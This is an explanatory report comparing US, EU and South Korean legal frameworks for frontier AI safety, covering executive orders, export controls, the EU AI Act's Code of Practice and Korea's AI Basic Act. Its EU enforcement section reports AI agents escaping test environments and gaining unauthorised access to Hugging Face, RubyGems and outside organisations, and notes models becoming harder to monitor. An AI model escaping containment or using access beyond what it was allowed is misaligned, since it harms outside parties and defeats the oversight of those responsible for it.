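# National Frameworks for Frontier AI Safety: Executive Action, Legislation and Case-by-Case Intervention

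## How governments can set safety requirements for frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Governments have begun to require the companies that develop these models to take safety measures such as testing before release, guarding against theft, and reporting to an official body when something goes wrong. The European Union and South Korea have written their requirements into statutes. The US federal government has no such statute and has used executive orders, voluntary agreements and, in 2026, orders to individual companies.

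A framework is a government document that sets out which models it covers, what their developers must or should do, and who checks. The legal instrument determines whether developers are only asked to run a test or can be fined for not running it, so two frameworks can include the same test and differ greatly in effect. The instrument also affects a company's chance of fighting the requirement in court and how easily the next government can undo it.

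### The dangers

Concern about cyberattacks led the US government to act on frontier AI in 2026. A model that writes software well can also search software for flaws that nobody has reported yet ("zero-day" vulnerabilities) and write code to exploit them. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), mentions both abilities in its account of the models that the US government restricted in June.

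The worry about biological weapons is that a model could give someone with little training the expert help now needed to make a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. This danger is the hardest of these to demonstrate before it happens, which is a problem for lawmakers because they usually act after a disaster. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI regulation, gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The study argues that a disaster with a system more intelligent than people might leave no chance to legislate afterwards.

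### Training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For ordinary language models a simple approximation works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

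Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 50 trillion (5 × 10^13) tokens would require 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take about 87 days to train it.

Training compute appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate it from the training plan, before there is a model to test. But it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods let later models reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops matching the level of ability its drafters had in mind. A government can instead test capability directly, as Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 does with a classified threshold for cyber capability.

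### Pledges and agency guidance

A company's own promise is the weakest form of safety requirement. The company writes it, often after some encouragement from a government, and can change it at any time. Breaking a safety promise is not in itself punishable under any statute, although a consumer regulator might treat a false public promise as deception. A company that breaks its promise mainly risks damage to its reputation.

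Agency guidance comes from a public body but has little legal force. The standard American example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave NIST broad authority to develop technical standards but, as Mark and Scher point out, no authority to enforce them or penalise anyone who departs from them. An agency can publish or withdraw a general statement of policy quickly because it does not have to ask for public comment. Courts usually decline to review guidance because it does not change anyone's legal position. If an agency starts to treat its guidance as binding, however, a court can strike it down as a rule that should have gone through public comment.

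The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) groups both instruments under "soft law" and credits them with speed and with involving companies in writing the rules that will govern them. Pledges can also supply the text of later law, and Mark and Scher regard the published safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as incomplete but ready templates for it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) is more critical, arguing that large developers benefit from voluntary schemes because the schemes lend them the state's legitimacy and can keep smaller competitors out. These views are compatible, since a pledge can help both the public and the company that drafted it. When their interests conflict, however, nobody can force the company to keep its pledge.

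### Executive orders and the steel case

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can sign one in a day, and a successor can revoke it just as quickly, as President Trump did in January 2025 with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution already gives the president power over that company.

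The leading case on this limit is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman feared the strike would disrupt the supply of weapons, and a few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Less than eight weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the seizure.

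Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the president to seize property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and complained that the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, was too slow and cumbersome for an emergency. It relied instead on the president's constitutional powers taken together, including his command of the armed forces. Black replied that Truman's order resembled a statute because it gave reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule of conduct, and authorised an official to write further regulations. He concluded that the power to make such law belongs to Congress "in both good and bad times."

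Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but treated presidential power as a matter of degree, and later courts have relied more on his reasoning than on Black's. In the passage that Open Casebook excerpts, Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. This weakened Truman's case because Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947.

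An executive order requiring AI developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model would face the same objection. It would set a rule of conduct for private companies and appoint an official to fill in the details, without an act of Congress authorizing it. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary review of new models and invokes no statute, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made that review compulsory on the order's authority alone. The best case for presidential action is a real emergency in which Congress is too slow, but Truman's lawyers argued this in wartime and lost. Mark and Scher allow that emergency-powers legislation could support restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency, but the president's power would still come from a statute.

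### Borrowed statutes

A president who wants to bind AI companies without a new law therefore has to rely on an existing one written for another purpose. Presidents have drawn most of this authority from three bodies of law.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 to get industry to supply the Korean War. In 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, it renewed only three of the Act's seven original titles and dropped the power to requisition property, which Truman's lawyers had found cumbersome. The surviving titles let a president require suppliers to prioritize government orders, pay firms to expand production, and demand information from companies. Wilfully disobeying a priority order carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists uses since then ranging from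 missile production to deliveries of baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention.

Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act (DPA) could not support a licensing scheme for AI. On a generous reading, they say, a president could use it to make cloud providers report large training runs or turn away customers whom the government has not vetted. But they argue that the Act exists to secure supplies, which a ban on releasing a model would not do. They also expect problems under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it settles a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike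 down a climate rule that would have restructured the electricity market. Executive Order 14110 rested partly on the DPA, but nobody challenged it in court before its repeal, so no judge has ruled on the question.

Another practical weakness is that most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. It lapsed altogether for part of October and November 2025, and Congress then set a new expiry date of September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill to add five years. In October the administration announced that it would use DPA funding to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). A safety requirement based on the Act would depend on Congress continuing to renew it.

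Under US procurement law, a 1949 statute lets the president set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency, and agencies can write safety conditions into their contracts. These conditions bind only companies that want the government's business, and the penalty for breaking them is losing that business. Agencies can also exclude a supplier as a security risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. Courts have limited what the government can require of contractors. In 2021, several blocked an order that required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19.

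The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Secretary of Commerce control over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign parties that may not receive them, and issues or refuses licences. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. Criminal violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Of the statutes borrowed to regulate frontier AI, ECRA has the heaviest penalties and gives courts the smallest role.

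### Orders to a single company

Under ECRA, the Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter. The regulation, on the website of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets the bureau notify the company individually, amend the regulations or publish a separate notification. The individual notice is much the quickest. It takes effect at once, with no period for public comment, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government does not publish the letters, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule.

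In June 2026 Commerce used such a letter against two AI models for the first time. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later. According to S&P Global, the head of BIS later said when questioned that the bureau handles these letters differently from licence applications.

The government can act this quickly because ECRA exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The APA mainly requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them, and allows people harmed by a decision to ask a court to set it aside. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions from both provisions, with narrow exceptions for penalty proceedings. The same section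 requires the president to notify two congressional committees in advance of amendments to the export regulations, but a letter to one company is not an amendment and so doesn't require this notice.

The remaining option is *ultra vires* review, in which a court asks whether an agency has acted entirely outside its powers. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how limited this option is. Commerce had put the company, which ran a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on its list of restricted parties over alleged forced labour. The company denied the allegation and argued that the provision creating the list refers to weapons, terrorism and similar threats, while human rights appear only in another subsection. That argument would have been respectable in an ordinary case, but here the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and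 had broken a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory." It could not, because ECRA also authorises any other action that is necessary to carry out the Act and not prohibited by law.

The court quoted an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and gave extra deference because the case involved national security. It doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever qualify. It also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the provision, although the company argued that Congress was unlikely to grant a power that Commerce already had. An AI developer that challenged an is-informed letter could expect all of the same responses.

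Companies can still, in principle, bring constitutional claims against individual export decisions. The law review article *Contrary to National Security* finds their due process arguments compelling, but also finds that the companies making them have struggled so far. The defence of the arrangement is that export decisions often depend on secret intelligence, and that a month of public comment would give an adversary a month to stock up. This is persuasive for a shipment of chips to a military supplier, but weaker for a product with millions of domestic users, because the company and the public then have a greater stake in knowing the reasons.

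### Rules after notice and comment

The ordinary way for a US agency to bind a whole industry is rulemaking. An agency needs a statute that gives it authority over the subject, and the penalties for breaking the rule come from that statute. Mark and Scher set out the timetable for a significant rule:

1. The agency drafts a proposal and sends it to the White House budget office, which can take up to 90 days over its review.
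2. The agency publishes the proposal and takes comments, usually for 30 to 60 days and for as long as 180 if the rule is complex.
3. The agency responds to the comments and drafts the final rule, and the budget office has up to another 90 days.

The steps for issuing a federal rule take around eight months, not counting drafting. If the rule requires developers to file standard reports, a separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher conclude that a regulator on this schedule could not keep up with frontier models, and they urge Congress to write exceptions into any licensing law.

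The APA already allows some shortcuts. It exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, and it lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause." Courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, but the D.C. Circuit accepted it for a 2003 rule that let the government revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds, even though the rule was issued well over a year after the September 11 attacks. A district court rejected the exception for the COVID-19 mask requirement on public transport and blocked the requirement.

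Courts review agency rules much more closely than actions under ECRA. A court will set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also decide what the underlying statute means without deferring to the agency. The Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's chapter on judicial review, which does not apply to actions under ECRA, so an AI company that receives an export-control letter cannot simply rely on *Loper Bright*.

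These protections apply to repeal as well. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the standard case on arbitrary rulemaking, the Supreme Court rejected an agency's attempt to scrap a car-safety requirement without adequate reasons. By contrast, Commerce announced in a press release on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export rule that covered the numerical weights of advanced models. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Developers had already been free of it for months when the Government Accountability Office concluded, in a decision that Congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress vote them down.

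### Statutes

Only a statute can create a duty, a penalty and a regulator where none existed. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each house override a veto. Passing a statute can take years, and so can repealing one, because repeal requires another statute. American states can also legislate, except where federal law displaces theirs. In parliamentary systems, the government normally has a majority in the legislature, so ministers can turn their policies into law more easily.

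Courts can strike down a statute for violating the Constitution, but not for being bad policy. For a US licensing law, the most likely ground for a challenge is freedom of speech, since models produce text and some judges have treated software as expression. Mark and Scher expect a well-drafted law to survive. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even legal training for peaceful purposes when it was given to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was near. Their analogy suggests that a court would probably accept the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons as a reason to restrict a model's release, but might find the risk of loss of control too abstract.

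A statute may still leave the details to an agency, which then needs time to write the rules. Congress can shorten that process by exempting the agency from notice and comment. Unlike ECRA, such a statute could keep full judicial review.

For the United States, the instruments compare like this:

| Instrument | Who makes it | Does it bind a private company? | Penalty | Court review | Time to make and to repeal |
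|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The company | No | Loss of reputation; possibly a deception claim | Almost none | Days; the company can drop it at will |
| Agency guidance | An agency such as NIST | No | None | Rare, unless the agency treats it as binding | Weeks to months; withdrawal can be immediate |
| Executive order | The president | Only through a power in a statute or the Constitution | Whatever that statute provides | Yes, as in *Youngstown* | A day for either |
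| Order to one company | An agency with power under an existing statute | Yes, the company that receives it | Under ECRA, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison | Under ECRA, very narrow | Hours to days for either |
| Rule after notice and comment | An agency with authority from Congress | Yes, everyone it covers | Whatever the authorising statute provides | Full review under the APA | Eight months or more; repeal normally takes the same procedure |
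| Statute | Congress, or a state legislature | Yes, everyone it covers | Whatever the legislature chooses, within the Constitution | Constitutional challenges | Months to years; repeal takes another statute |

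## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union regulates frontier AI by statute. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, applies directly in all 27 member states and binds every company that offers an AI model there, wherever it is based. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. That chapter, Articles 51 to 56, contains the EU's rules for frontier AI.

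### Two tiers of models

The lower tier covers all general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition is open to interpretation, so the European Commission has issued guidelines with a rule of thumb. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

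The upper tier consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would slightly exceed this threshold. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would exceed it in under three days. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher.

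A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. This does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end when it tells the provider so.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. This lets it cover efficient models that a compute threshold would miss. The criteria, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces from the Act's recitals, include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider can later ask the Commission to release its model from the designation, but must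 wait six months and give new reasons.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to both tiers, and its duties mostly concern information. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 also requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

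The safety requirements are in *Article 55*, which applies only to the upper tier. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay," along with possible corrective measures;
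- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

A company could not tell from Article 55 alone whether it was complying, because the article does not specify how much risk is too much, how many days make a delay "undue," or which attackers the company's cybersecurity has to stop.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the detail

Legislators left these questions to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover Article 53, and the third, on safety and security, covers Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter at the time the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

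That chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. The first is for a company to write a safety policy explaining how it will carry out the others. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and reviews the policy at least once a year.

Every signatory must next consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched and found nobody qualified.

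The company then defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For biological weapons, a model in a low tier might help an amateur no more than a search engine does, while a model in a high tier could guide the amateur through production. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as the next level of danger.

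To decide whether the risks are acceptable, the company compares its results with the tiers and leaves a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. It may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or take it off the market. The company makes this decision itself, and the EU system is not a licensing scheme because neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office's approval before release.

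Mitigation covers both the model's behaviour and its security. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first. The company must also say which attackers, including insiders, its security is intended to withstand, and protect the model's unreleased weights accordingly.

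All of this goes into a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The report gives the test results, the outside evaluators' findings, the reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The company normally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

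The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

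While an incident remains unresolved the company reports every four weeks, and it owes a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

### Who signed, and what a signature changes

In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 28 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list either.

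Articles 53 and 55 bind companies whether or not they sign the Code, so they apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. Signing changes how a company proves that it meets these duties. A signatory can point to the Code, while a company that has not signed must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and have the Commission assess them. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that such companies might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories' incomplete compliance with the Code as good faith during the first year. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

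Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, according to the European Parliament briefing. Following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would create that presumption, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

### The AI Office's powers

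The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole charge of enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are not enough to determine whether a provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

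The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The company can appeal to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, a much fuller review than an American company can get of an export-control letter.

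### What the Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers in the upper tier got additional questions about Article 55. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Office used these first requests to ask how companies protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The Office separately pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

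It soon faced harder cases. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models got out of testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission could not yet impose fines in May.

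On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order." He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to AFP remarks quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on Euronews reporting.

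In November the Commission asked further questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had announced no fine and no restriction on any model.

One obstacle is a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the investigation as a test of that question. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is hard to apply to an unreleased model because it is product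 legislation. The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

The Commission can cite Article 55, which expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions," but an agent that breaks out of a simulation is not obviously undergoing such testing, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission's position looks strongest when the company later sells the model and weakest when the model never leaves the lab. Only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle the question.

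### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the "digital omnibus," entered into force on July 27, 2026, less than a week before the enforcement powers began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

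The omnibus did not change the duties of model providers. The Commission's consolidated text flags every passage that the omnibus changed, and it flags nothing in Articles 51 or 53. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the changes, including later deadlines, new bans and a larger role for the AI Office, and lists none to the duties in Article 55.

According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has exclusive oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If a frontier company such as OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office therefore supervises it under the Act, rather than a national authority.

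### Criticisms and replies

Critics complain most often about cost. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and that the omnibus only gave the EU more time. But she mainly criticizes the rules for high-risk systems, which cover far more companies than Article 55. The Code's safety chapter applies to a small number of providers, and many of its measures were already common practice among them. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a late draft of the Code with the published policies of more than a dozen AI companies and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures.

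This works well for the largest developers but less well for smaller ones. As training gets cheaper, more companies will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold with models well behind the frontier. They can ask the Commission for an exemption, but must meet all the duties while they wait.

The Commission could fix this by raising the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Experts can revise the Code without any change to the law. The Act took more than three years to get from proposal to publication, but the omnibus, a full amendment of the statute, needed only about eight months. These faster routes weaken the complaint that the law changes too slowly for AI. Legislators spent much of their effort on the omnibus postponing rules, though, and a future majority could weaken Article 55 just as quickly.

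The most serious criticism is that the system depends on companies to assess themselves. The provider defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. Supporters of an open letter summarised by Uuk, including two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learnt of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

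Defenders can answer that the companies know their models best, and that the Act lets the Office check their work by testing a model itself, hearing from whistleblowers and fining companies for misleading answers. These are real powers, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff when enforcement began. OpenAI's unreported incident in May shows how much can go wrong when the Office has to wait for companies to report incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that even a recall has limits, because a provider can say that it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators spell out safeguards they could require in advance, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

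## South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea also regulates frontier AI by statute, but its rules are shorter than the EU's and its fines far smaller. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Its purpose is to protect human rights and dignity while strengthening national competitiveness (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Much of the Act concerns competitiveness. The official contents page lists 17 of the 46 articles under the chapter on AI technology and industry (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026). Only Article 32 sets safety duties specifically for the most powerful models.

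On the day the law took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called these duties a world first. This is true only if the comparison is limited to individual countries, because the EU's duties for frontier developers had applied since August 2025.

The Act also requires labels on AI-generated content and regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy, health care and lending. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a frontier system could fall under both the high-impact rules and Article 32. Its operator would then have two sets of duties.

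### The Act, the decree and the notice

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy of four kinds of document, of which only the guidelines at the bottom are non-binding. For frontier models, they divide the work like this:

| Document | Who issues it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | The safety duties, the minister's powers and the maximum fine |
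| Enforcement decree | The president | The compute threshold and the other conditions for coverage |
| Notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | How to carry out the duties, including deadlines for reporting incidents |
| Guidelines | The ministry and public agencies | Advice, examples and checklists |

Article 32 of the Act applies to AI trained with more than a certain amount of compute. It leaves the amount to a presidential decree, which does not need a vote in the National Assembly, and the methods of compliance to a notice from the ministry. That notice was still a draft in late August 2026, seven months after the duties took effect.

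### Which models Article 32 covers

The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The ministry took account of American practice, including California's SB 53, which uses the same number. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would reach this threshold in about 29 days.

Two conditions must hold in addition to the compute requirement, according to BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), a submission from a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer must have used the most advanced AI technology, and the AI must put people's lives, bodily safety and fundamental rights at serious risk on a large scale.

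This makes coverage much easier to dispute than in the EU, where the duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold and the provider has to argue for an exemption. A developer in South Korea can argue that its model is not advanced or dangerous enough, and neither condition has a numerical threshold. BSA is inconsistent on this point, because later in the same submission it treats any AI above 10^26 FLOP as covered.

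The conditions also leave a gap for capable models trained with less compute. According to BSA, the rules now in force exclude any model below 10^26 FLOP from Article 32, regardless of its capabilities. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a dangerous model that used less compute than the EU threshold. Baker Botts describes a similar route in the Korean drafts, for systems "otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk.

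When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. It is unclear how many do now. The leading models of late 2026 almost certainly meet the condition about advanced technology. In September, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (Park, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, noted that people were citing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the first example of artificial general intelligence. Whether such a model falls under Article 32 therefore depends on its training compute, which developers often keep secret, and on the ministry's view of the risk.

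### What a covered developer must do

Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle, from training to use. The developer must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. Like Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, Article 32 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The developer doesn't need the ministry's approval before release.

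The draft notice would add detail, mainly on safety incidents, which it defines as cases in which a malfunction or similar cause actually harms someone's life, body or fundamental rights, or seriously harms public safety. The developer would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an incident and describe its initial response within seven days of that first report. It would also have to report the cause, the scale of the harm and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

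BSA objects that these deadlines are too short and the definition too loose. Fundamental rights under South Korea's constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation, so a company might not know whether a wrong answer from a chatbot counts as an incident. It might then report trivial errors, or look for fewer risks so that it has less to report. BSA wants the ministry to list specific harms, such as death or serious injury, and to count the deadlines only from when the company confirms an incident.

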